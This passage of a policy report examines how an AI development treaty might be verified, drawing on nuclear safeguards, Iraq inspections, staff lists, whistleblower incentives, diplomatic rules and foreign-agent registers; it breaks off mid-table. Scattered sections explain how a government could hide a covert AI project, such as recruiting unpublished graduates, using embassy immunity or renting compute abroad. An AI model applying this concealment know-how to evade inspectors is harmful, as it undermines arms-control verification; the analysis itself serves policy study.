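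The IAEA then added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. By September 1993, after counting unreported material used in the weapons programme, it could reconcile the first inventory with the highly enriched uranium that the smaller, pilot plant could have produced. Its work on the low-enriched uranium continued. South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002. The agency first included it among states with no indication of undeclared activity in its statement for 2010, nineteen years after the original declaration.

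The accounts revealed a discrepancy, but the explanation came from the government. The inspectors also depended on South African officials for access to closed plants and old operating records. Hooper observes that such historical investigations may require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide.

North Korea's declaration also failed to match the inspectors' measurements, as the first inspections under its safeguards agreement showed that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. It cooperated well at first, but its cooperation quickly declined as problems emerged, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether its first report was complete. Comparing the declaration with physical evidence had exposed a false statement but had not revealed how much plutonium North Korea had. The country later announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation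 Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and built its own.

### The track record of nuclear verification

Baker's 2023 review finds that no country acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to that treaty, although seven members pursued them. It also finds no known attempt to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under full safeguards. Safeguards failed at undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under basic safeguards agreements, which were not enough for the IAEA to detect them.

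The Additional Protocol has no known failure on that scale, but it has had few serious tests. Baker counts Iran as the one known case of a country that appeared to pursue nuclear weapons while the protocol applied. The agency asked to sample three suspected sites, at least some of which other states had told it about, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Inspectors established that undeclared activities had taken place, but one case is weak evidence of how many others they would detect, because any programme that stayed secret would be missing from the record.

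Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding suspect locations. An intelligence agency may know about a building but fail to persuade other governments, because it cannot reveal its sources and serves one side's interests. The declaration and the right to inspect let the IAEA test the tip and publish a more credible finding. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in a 2008 study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment that in some circumstances inspectors need more authority than the protocol provides.

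### Biological declarations that nobody inspects

South Africa also had secret chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, but international inspectors verified only the end of its nuclear programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and expanded the exchange in 1991.

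The annual returns are confidence-building measures that cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members filed in any one year, and participation has only recently risen to around half or slightly more. No international inspectorate checks the returns, because states have never agreed to create one.

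The Soviet Union showed how little such a system can do against deliberate deception. It joined the convention while running a huge biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

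The Soviet government took part in the annual exchange from its start in 1987 without disclosing the offensive programme. Western governments learned much about its scale from a scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia admitted past offensive work in its return that year. The United States has continued to call Russia's account incomplete.

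The Soviet returns put on record statements that later evidence contradicted. But the exchange gave inspectors no right to question officials or visit a suspect laboratory when a declaration conflicted with other evidence. A long list of genuine laboratories might also look like openness, falsely reassuring anyone who could not check what was missing.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing two incomplete lists of projects can sometimes give an estimate of how many exist in total. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark some animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

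Suppose a country declares 200 AI projects. A verifying state searches independently and finds 80, of which 60 are on the declaration.

| | Found independently | Not found independently | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Declared | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not declared | 20 | about 47 (estimated) | about 67 |
| Total | 80 | about 187 | about 267 |

Three quarters of the projects that the search found were on the declaration. If the declaration also covers three quarters of all projects, the total is 200 divided by 0.75, or about 267. The general formula is:

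Estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

The two lists together contain 220 different projects, so the estimate implies that about 47 are on neither. Even if all the method's assumptions held, the 95% range for the total would still be roughly 240 to 295 projects because of chance alone.

The calculation depends on declared and undeclared projects being equally easy for the search to find. But a government that leaves a project off its declaration will probably also stop the project's staff from publishing and disguise its purchases, which makes the project harder to find. When projects are hidden from both lists, the estimate is too low. Suppose the country has 50 more projects, hidden so well that the search finds none of them. The numbers in the calculation stay the same, so the estimate is still 267, but the true total is now 317.

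Other errors push the estimate up. If 10 of the 20 apparently undeclared projects are declared projects under different names, correcting the error raises the overlap to 70 and lowers the estimate to about 229. Searching specifically for undeclared projects would also make the overlap unusually small and the estimate too high. Both states need to agree on what counts as one project, since a laboratory might describe the same work as one programme or twelve experiments.

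The 20 unmatched projects are more useful to an inspector than the estimated total because each one has a name or a place that the verifying state can ask about.

### Updating when a search finds nothing

Like a blank registry entry, a failed search should reduce suspicion only to the extent that the search was likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert AI project, and that a search would find such a project 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

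Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would contain a project and 900 would not. The search would find 90 of the projects and miss 10. It would therefore find nothing in 910 cases, 10 of which would contain a project. Finding nothing thus lowers the probability of a project from 10% to about 1%.

If 100 of 1,000 cases involve a project, a search that finds a project half the time would miss 50. Of the 950 cases with no finding, 50 would have a project, so the estimated chance of a project would fall from 10% to about 5% when the search finds nothing. A search with a 10% chance of success would lower it only to about 9%.

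Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches, each with a 50% chance of detecting a project, both found nothing, the estimated chance of a hidden project would fall to just under 3%. But if both rely on the same satellite images and the project is underground, the second search leaves the figure at about 5%.

The chance that a search would find a hidden site is hard to estimate. The IAEA can estimate the chance of detection for a measurement in a declared plant because it knows how many containers there are and how accurate its instruments are, but nobody has a comparable figure for searching an entire country. If a verifying state assumes 90% when the true figure is 50%, and its search finds nothing, it will report a 1% chance that a hidden site exists when it should report 5%.

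### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, so if a plant received more material than it can account for, they know that some is missing before they know where it went. South Africa's discrepancy came to light in this way. AI has no equivalent material. Copying a model leaves no such gap in the accounts, and a training run leaves no particles for an inspector to collect on a cloth. Chip accounting could be a partial substitute, but it would cover only hardware.

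The other steps depend much less on nuclear physics. A state could declare its AI projects, and others could compare the entries with publications, purchases and staff records, such as the list of scientists that Iraq gave inspectors in 2002. They could then ask questions and request access. An AI treaty would have to require states to answer these questions and let inspectors in.

The nuclear research declarations are probably the most useful model for the entries in an AI declaration. These could cover relevant research that a government funds, authorises or controls anywhere in the world, but they would need a different rule for basic research. Exempting it could leave out the small but important experiments that Scher describes, while including all of it would make every university computer science department report to inspectors.

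Ten-year plans would also need changing, since few governments could describe their AI research that far ahead. Plans covering fewer years, for large data centres and major training programmes, would be more realistic. A sudden order for thousands of chips might then contradict the declared plan, even if nobody knew what the chips were for.

Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI and discussed three in detail. The most feasible was a public database of AI publications, company announcements and other open sources, which independent researchers could build without permission from governments or developers. Voluntary reporting came next, because it depends on companies' willingness to take part. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware was the least feasible because it would need an international body with the authority to demand it. The database would miss projects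 whose staff publish nothing. The inventory might reveal unexplained computing capacity, but it would require a new agreement.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI training, provided that researchers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly. The history of nuclear inspections shows why speed matters. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA had to ask each country separately to accept the Additional Protocol, and decades later some still had not.

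## What can staff lists, interviews and informants reveal?

Nuclear declarations mostly cover places, materials and projects, but a verifying state can also ask who did the work. UN inspectors tried this in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, and this is still the best-documented test of a staff list.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave inspectors the legal right to the names of all current and former personnel in Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. Inspectors could also question anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC)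 handled the rest.

### Iraq's list and the UN's files

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, asked Iraq for the names in a letter of 12 December 2002. Iraq supplied more than 500 across the four fields later that month, according to UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002).

Blix compared the list with the UN's own files in *An Update on Inspection* (2003), his statement to the Security Council on 27 January. Iraq had named about 400 people connected with its biological, chemical and missile programmes. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, had interviewed or otherwise identified more than 3,500, roughly nine for every name on Iraq's list. Iraq added about 80 names after Blix raised the matter in Baghdad. He did not say how many of Iraq's names were already in the files, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many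 people Iraq had left out.

The comparison was possible only because UNSCOM had spent years collecting names. A new AI inspectorate would have no such records and might accept a list of 400 names as complete.

Iraq later provided more names. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 31 lists of scientists in all, five of which included experts who had handled or destroyed banned materials. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix welcomed a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons material in 1991. Iraq had destroyed the material without UN supervision and said it had no documents left to prove this, so witnesses mattered a great deal. Some people on the later lists had helped destroy anthrax, but the UN withdrew its inspectors before they could interview them.

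The inspectors found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, but they did find that the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had declared, could fly further than the 150 km the UN allowed. After the invasion, American-led investigators searched the country without the restrictions that UNMOVIC had faced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Illicit Weapons Gone Since Early '90s, CIA Says* (2004), they concluded that Iraq had not made or held any weapons of mass destruction for more than a decade and had no staff in place to revive the programmes.

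Blix was right that the list was far too short, but the missing names did not lead to a hidden arsenal. The resolution asked for former staff as well as current ones, so Iraq could omit thousands of people without having any active programme to hide. In his June 2003 statement, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix warned against assuming that something exists because it is unaccounted for. The same caution applies to people missing from a staff list. A government might omit a scientist to protect a secret project, but it might also have poor records or disagree about who counts as staff.

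### Interviews in Baghdad

Most people UNMOVIC asked to interview in private refused. By 27 January it had asked 11, and all insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at the government's own monitoring office. A day later it had asked 16 and still had not held a private interview, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003). One person arrived with an official and would not speak without a witness.

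Blix suggested that interviewees may have wanted a witness to prove that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Scientists would have had this reason whether or not they knew of hidden weapons, so a refusal to be interviewed alone was weak evidence either way.

Three people who had refused interviews on UNMOVIC's terms agreed to them just before Blix arrived for talks in February, and he called the interviews informative. The timing suggests that the government's attitude mattered at least as much as the scientists' own wishes. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted the terms, according to a transcript of Blix's statement from CNN (2003). He told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested,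 Arms Control Today reports.

Blix said afterwards that the regime had made the credibility of every interview doubtful. But names and tips could still lead to better evidence. A government's intelligence led UNMOVIC to a scientist's home, where inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that researchers sometimes took papers home, while Blix suspected an attempt to hide them. Either way, inspectors could study the documents without having to trust the scientist.

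### What Hussein Kamil revealed

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamil (also spelled Kamel), Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes and knew far more than an ordinary scientist. He defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors in Amman.

Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk five weeks before Kamil defected, although people often credit him with exposing its biological weapons programme. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* describes how UNSCOM's scientists had already worked out that Iraq had probably bought certain items for banned activities. In July Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons, but soon after Kamil left it dropped that denial and handed over a large collection of documents. His defection produced evidence partly because Iraqi officials did not know what he would say.

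Kamil told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, and that he had ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons himself. He also said that Iraq had dismantled and hidden two missile launchers, and he described a nuclear project, with buried equipment, that the inspectors did not know about. He seems to have been right about the chemical and biological weapons. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the head of the later American investigation also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles of both after the 1991 war.

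Kamil's account did little to reassure anyone at the time. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, inspectors questioned Iraqi information more closely after his defection and increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left, which the report calls a recipe for unending inspections. Governments also used his evidence selectively. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, cited him in making the case against Iraq, although Newsweek reported that Kamil had described the weapons as destroyed. Democracy Now! drew attention to the Newsweek report shortly before the 2003 war.

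Another Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and his stories became part of the American case for war. UNMOVIC looked for such vehicles and found none, and he later admitted that he had made the stories up. Blix advised inspectors to analyse intelligence critically and said they benefit most when it comes from more than one source. Having several sources protects inspectors only if the sources are independent, since two agencies may be repeating the same informant.

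### Checking a list of AI researchers

An AI staff list would have to cover more people than the UN's Iraqi files did. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide. That number depends on which jobs count, so an agreement would need to specify which jobs to include before anyone could call a list incomplete.

A verifying state would first build its own file of people from scientific papers, conference programmes, patents, public code and professional profiles, then compare it with the inspected state's list. Names alone are a poor basis for matching because, for example, many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, and people change employers. Past workplaces, co-authors and research topics can help analysts tell two people apart.

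Each kind of record has its own gaps:

- Papers show who worked with whom, but leading AI companies publish only part of their research and some staff never appear as authors.
- Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a patent says more about where an inventor used to work. Governments can also keep a sensitive patent secret, as the United States can under a 1951 law.
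- Payroll, tax and pension records are much better evidence of a current job, but the inspected state controls them and could falsify them. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring.

Analysts can also look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, as Flyorov did with American physicists in 1942. Suppose a country has 20,000 AI researchers who normally publish, and 10% of them stop each year for ordinary reasons. If a covert project then recruits 100 of the others, about 2,100 people will stop publishing that year, and fewer than 5% of them will work on the project.

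Several researchers who stop publishing at the same time are stronger evidence of an undeclared project than one who stops. If 30 co-authors all stop within a few months and none of them appears at a new employer, ordinary career changes become a less likely explanation. The analyst could then ask the inspected state where they work and request interviews with a few of them. A careful government could avoid this pattern by recruiting young graduates with no publications, or by telling its researchers to keep publishing harmless work.

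Even an accurate staff list would show only where people officially worked. Someone who spends three days a week on a declared medical project and two on a covert one would still appear under the right name and employer. Inspectors could still use the list to find people to interview.

### Interviews, signatures and rewards

Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the six layers of their proposed verification framework, and judge that these could be ready sooner than new monitoring technology. They are less sure how well the methods would work. Interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they remain.

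In Scher's version, inspectors would ask researchers and officials whether they had done forbidden work since the rules took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies by interviewing colleagues separately and comparing their accounts with computer logs or travel records.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In Iraq, though, the presence of officials made people afraid to speak, and Blix thought interviews with no third party and no recording would be the most credible. An observer from a neutral country might protect the interviewee from both sides, but the home government could still punish them afterwards.

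Written attestations would cost less. Scher proposes that organisations periodically provide statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way or planned. A similar American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Asking several employees to sign gives each of them a personal reason to find out what their employer is doing. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent adversary. A government running a covert project could choose signatories who know nothing about it, and would be very unlikely to prosecute any who lied on its behalf.

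Whistleblowers can reveal a project that inspectors did not know to ask about. Scher recommends secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and offers of asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on the programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

The SEC can pay whistleblowers from fines because it has power over the companies it punishes. An AI inspectorate would be unlikely to collect a fine from a government caught running a secret laboratory, so member states would have to fund the rewards themselves. The informant would also face greater dangers than most SEC whistleblowers, possibly including a treason charge. Kamil returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and armed relatives killed him within days.

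Large rewards might also attract fabricators like Curveball. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by paying only after it has confirmed a report, but a truthful informant might then wait years for the money.

Scher suggests that leaders encourage reports by publicly declaring secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites the 1973 order by James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, for staff to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled about 700 pages. Such an order works only if the leader wants the information, and a leader who had approved the covert project would not.

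Polygraphs are the weakest of these tools. They record signs such as breathing and sweating while someone answers questions. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all personnel but, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, adds that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. If a test wrongly flagged one honest person in ten, testing 20,000 researchers would put about 2,000 innocent people under suspicion. Scher still thinks that a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But a trained liar who passes might gain unwarranted trust.

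### How likely is someone to talk?

The more people know about a covert project, the more chances there are for one of them to expose it. Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year, and that each person's decision is independent of everyone else's. For *n* insiders with a yearly chance *p* each, the formula is:

Chance of at least one exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Insiders | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in five years |
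|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% |

The 0.1% rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for secret AI projects. At 0.01%, a project with 1,000 insiders would have the same 10% yearly risk as one with 100 insiders at 0.1%.

The assumption that insiders act independently is even more doubtful, because people on the same project share a government, an employer and often a belief in the work. If half of all covert projects had staff who never talk, and each person in the other half had a 0.2% yearly chance of talking, the average would still be 0.1%. But a verifying state that does not know which kind of project it faces should put the yearly chance of exposure for 1,000 insiders at 43%, down from 63%. Over five years the figure would be about 50%, down from 99%, because waiting longer does not help if the staff never talk.

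Fear also affects many potential informants at the same time. If a government watches its scientists' phones and holds their passports, all of them become less likely to talk. A political crisis could have the opposite effect, and several people might come forward after years of silence.

The chance of a leak also depends on how many staff know the project's purpose. If only 50 of 1,000 know it, the chance that one of them will reveal it in a given year is about 5%. The other 950 might still report something useful, such as an unmarked building full of AI chips, even if they could not explain what it was for.

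The simple calculation would have been far off for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s onwards. Even if only 10,000 of them had known enough to expose the programme, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, there would have been about ten exposures a year. But the first senior defector didn't reach the West until 1989. Closed borders, a civilian cover story and strict internal secrecy probably all helped to prevent exposure. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, also kept its purpose from most of its workers, but a few well-placed scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

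AI researchers may be more likely to talk about secret work than Soviet biologists were. Many have worked abroad, have friends at rival laboratories and could find a well-paid job elsewhere. It would be harder for them to talk or leave if a government moved them to a closed site and took away their passports.

### What happens when AI does the research

A covert project that used AI systems to do some of the research would need fewer people. Company figures from 2026 suggest how quickly staffing needs are changing, although none measures how many staff a secret project could do without.

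Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so even if Claude writes 80% of the code, it does not follow that 80% of the staff are unnecessary.

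OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who wrote the original papers rejected both sets of results.

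Even a partial reduction in staff would make detection harder. If AI let 100 people do work that once took 1,000, the yearly chance of exposure in the simple calculation would fall from 63% to 10%. With ten people it would be 1%. The remaining staff would probably also be the most trusted, so each might be less likely to talk.

Scher expects AI systems to eventually do most AI research, and perhaps all of it. Until then, a covert project needs both experts and computing power, but afterwards it might need only computing power. He adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. But if inspectors knew where the systems were running, they could monitor them far more closely than they could monitor people, without raising the same legal and moral objections.

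Any large project would still have some human witnesses, because somebody has to buy the chips, connect the electricity and repair the cooling system. These people may know little about AI, so a staff list limited to researchers would leave out some of the most useful witnesses.

### Protecting the people on the list

Scientists have good reasons to fear being named on a foreign government's list. In 2007 the UN Security Council publicly named the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in a sanctions resolution. Attackers killed him near Tehran in 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Foreign intelligence agencies knew about him anyway, so the resolution may have made no difference to his death. But a confidential list of a country's best AI researchers would help a rival decide whom to recruit, blackmail or attack.

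Inspected states may also suspect that inspectors are spies. Iraq complained that UNMOVIC's questions were meant to gather intelligence, which Blix denied. UNSCOM's staff had mostly come on loan from national governments, and UNMOVIC acknowledged in its own review that there was a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence. UNMOVIC employed nearly all its inspectors directly to avoid this problem. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but would struggle to match the salaries companies offer people with the right skills.

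The inspected government may be a greater threat to the scientists than the inspectors are. Scher warns that officials could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A ministry could accuse a critic of working on a forbidden project, then search the critic's home under the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that lie detection would be open to similar abuse. Sting operations, another of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, would be too, since agents might pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory.

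The proposed safeguards mostly limit who falls under the system and who can use it. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to large-scale computing, which would not affect most academics, and favour narrow whistleblower programmes without public disclosure. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Resolution 1441 let interviewees leave Iraq with their families, but an AI agreement would also need a country willing to take them in permanently.

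Some of these protections would make detection harder. A list restricted to people who use large computing clusters would miss researchers testing new ideas on a few chips. Waiting for the international judge's approval could delay a search long enough for staff to destroy their records. In Scher's view, whistleblower channels pose little of this risk because inspectors can offer a safe way to report without watching everyone who might use it.

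## How does a host state find undeclared AI work by foreign officials?

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a state to tell the host state who works in its mission there. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, notes that almost every state has joined the treaty and that members mostly observe it. But this information doesn't cover what projects the staff work on, so the host has to find out by other means whether a science attaché is also running an AI programme.

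### What an embassy must tell its host

Article 10 requires the sending state to notify the host's foreign ministry when it appoints members of the mission, when they arrive and when they leave for good. The duty also covers their families and locally hired staff, but the sending state need not disclose a person's previous employer, technical training or daily work. It could therefore register an engineer from a defence ministry's AI laboratory as a second secretary without breaching Article 10. A military scientist who enters on an ordinary research visa is not a member of the mission, so the sending state does not have to notify the host.

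The host can ask for more information about military staff. Under Article 7, it may require the names of military, naval and air attachés in advance for its approval, which gives it time to look up their careers. Attachés handle much of the routine contact between armed forces and are expected to report home on what they see.

Article 11 lets the host keep a mission to a size it considers reasonable and normal. The host may also refuse a whole category of official, such as technology attachés, but only if it treats all countries alike. In September 1971, shortly after a KGB officer in the Soviet trade delegation defected, Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials as spies, barred another 15 from returning and capped the size of the Soviet missions.

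Under Article 9, a host can expel a diplomat at any time without explaining why, so it need not reveal how it learned of an AI project. This protects its sources but prevents outsiders from judging the evidence. The sending state can deny everything, expel a diplomat in return and pass the project to someone else.

Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is the biggest obstacle to an investigation. It bars the host's police from entering an embassy without the head of mission's consent, and it makes the building and its contents immune from search. Other articles protect diplomats' homes and the mission's documents. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Even then, British police searched the building only after Britain had broken off relations and the staff had left.

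An embassy could hide some AI research, though not a large training run. A server with eight H100 chips, enough for many of the small experiments that Scher describes, draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which would hardly show in a big office building's electricity bill. A run on thousands of chips would use enough electricity for the local power company to notice. The convention forbids a mission from using its premises in ways incompatible with its functions, so a secret laboratory might be a breach, but the host could not go in to check. Officials could also rent computing in a third country instead of keeping hardware in the building.

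### Declared intelligence officers

A "declared" intelligence officer is one whose real employer the sending state has revealed to the host, usually in confidence. The convention does not require this disclosure, and the officer's name goes on the embassy list either way.

States declare some intelligence officers because they want to work with the host's services. Agencies that share warnings about terrorism, for example, need to know whom to call. The arrangement also gives the host some leverage. In 2014, after German investigators found suspected American spies in German government offices, Germany asked the chief representative of US intelligence at the American embassy to leave.

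Other officers stay undeclared because their work, such as recruiting informants, would achieve little if the host's security service knew whom to follow. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats as undeclared intelligence officers. In 2024 it expelled the Russian defence attaché, whom it called an undeclared military intelligence officer. Britain already knew his name, rank and office, but could learn very little about his work from an accurate staff list.

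An undeclared officer interested in AI would probably spend more time recruiting researchers and acquiring code than writing it. A host's counter-intelligence service is therefore more likely to find the people and purchases that supply a project than the project itself. The service may also leave a known officer in place and watch them, because a replacement would be harder to identify.

### Spotting officers in published personnel lists

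During the Cold War, outsiders identified CIA officers by comparing official lists. John Marks, a former State Department official, explained how in *How to Spot a Spook*, published in the Washington Monthly in November 1974. CIA officers often posed as diplomats, but the State Department did not give them the same career status. Its Foreign Service List showed many of them as "reserve" officers, whereas most career diplomats were "Foreign Service officers". Other agencies' staff could also hold reserve status, so Marks recommended also checking the Biographic Register, which summarised each person's career. A vague earlier job as an analyst for the Army or the Air Force suggested CIA work.

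Jonathan Haslam's history of Soviet intelligence, *Near and Distant Neighbors* (2015), credits a KGB officer named Yuri Totrov with working out 26 indicators for identifying undercover CIA officers. They included gaps in a career record, unexplained moves between posts, and new arrivals who took over the same office and flat as a previous suspect. According to the book, CIA officials suspected a traitor, but the KGB had mostly been reading public records.

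Marks is the better source for the method because he described published records that any reader could check at the time. The account of Totrov appears to rest largely on recollections from the Soviet side, and former intelligence officers have reasons to exaggerate their successes. There is no known tally of how many of his identifications were right.

Lists of suspected intelligence officers are a related case, and they can contain many errors. *Who's Who in CIA*, an East German book published in 1968, named nearly 3,000 people. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who helped prepare it and later defected, said only about half of them worked for the CIA. Some of the false entries were deliberate, so the book's error rate is a poor guide to how often an honest analyst would be wrong.

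Combining several signs helps because each one alone flags many innocent people. Suppose an embassy has 200 staff, 10 of them intelligence officers. If 80% of the officers and 10% of everyone else have a gap in their career record, the gap would flag 8 officers and 19 others, so only 30% of the people flagged would be officers. If the analyst also requires a second, independent sign with the same rates, about 8 people remain and 77% of them are officers. In practice the signs may not be independent. For example, a diplomat who took three years off to care for a parent could have both a career gap and an odd sequence of postings.

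For AI, the host could check the embassy list as it would a list of researchers, and also compare it with visa applications and earlier postings. A commercial secretary who had published on machine learning at a military university would deserve a closer look, especially if the previous one had too. Such a match would give the host a reason to ask about the person, but would not show that the person is developing anything.

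The method fails against someone who is not listed under their real name. *Russian National Charged by DOJ With Acting as a Russian Agent*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the American charges against Sergey Cherkasov. Prosecutors allege that he was a Russian intelligence officer who studied in Washington under a false Brazilian identity. No court has tried the American charges, and the case does not involve AI, but a visiting AI researcher could use the same cover.

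### What registers of foreign agents would capture

Several countries require people and companies that act for a foreign government to register. Those who fail to register may be committing an offence, but the foreign government has not broken any promise to declare anything. For example, if a foreign defence ministry pays an engineer to train a model in a rented office, whether the engineer must register depends heavily on the country.

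The engineer would probably not have to register under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, which covers political activity, publicity work, raising or handing out money, and representing a foreign client before the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) lists eight exemptions, including diplomats, foreign officials, private non-political activities, and scholastic or scientific pursuits. It counts 104 registrations for Chinese clients from 2001 to 2021, against 148 each for Saudi Arabia and Japan. Public relations was the most common service for all countries, in about 60% of entries, and records of that work would not help anyone find a Chinese laboratory.

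A separate American law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, fits the case much better. It applies to anyone who does any kind of work in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Diplomats and openly acknowledged foreign officials are exempt. The law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), describes a further exception for commercial activity, which a ministry could try to use by hiring the engineer through an ordinary software contract.

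A covert engineer is unlikely to notify anyone, but section 951 lets prosecutors charge that failure without proving that the engineer stole anything. They still have to prove direction or control, which can be difficult. The law firm King & Spalding notes that two defendants won acquittals on section 951 charges in 2022.

Prosecutions have become rarer since 2022, when the Justice Department charged at least 25 people under section 951, the most since at least 2003 (The Japan Times, 2023). In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under section 951 and the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Saul Ewing, a law firm, found no significant new FARA prosecutions that year. TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal cases, recorded three section 951 prosecutions from October 2025 to May 2026. This figure is only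 roughly comparable with the 2022 figure, which counts people rather than prosecutions. On 16 September 2026 the department issued a public warning about both laws (Izant and Turgeon, *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*, 2026).

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025. Its first tier covers political influence on behalf of any foreign power. The enhanced tier is much broader, but the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* applies it only to specified powers, so far Russia and Iran. An engineer training a model in London would have to register if acting on instructions from the Russian government, but not from the Chinese or American government.

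Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme had 11 public entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). Registrations under the scheme's enhanced tier are published only if they concern political influence, so British investigators could check a suspected AI project against all of them, but outside researchers could not. In April, an MP asked about prosecutions, and Jarvis said the figure would appear in an annual report due after 30 June.

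Australia's scheme, which began in 2018, deals with influence on government and politics and would not normally cover the engineer. A committee review (Parliament of Australia, 2024) noted "with concern" the low number of registrations and minimal enforcement. Canada's new registry has a similar scope. It covers only arrangements that aim to influence a Canadian political or governmental process, and it exempts diplomats and foreign employees who act openly in their official role (Global News, *Canada's foreign influence registry is now active. Here's how it works*).

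| Register | Would the engineer have to register? | Available figures |
|---|---|---|
| US: FARA | Probably not | 104 registrations for Chinese clients, 2001–2021 |
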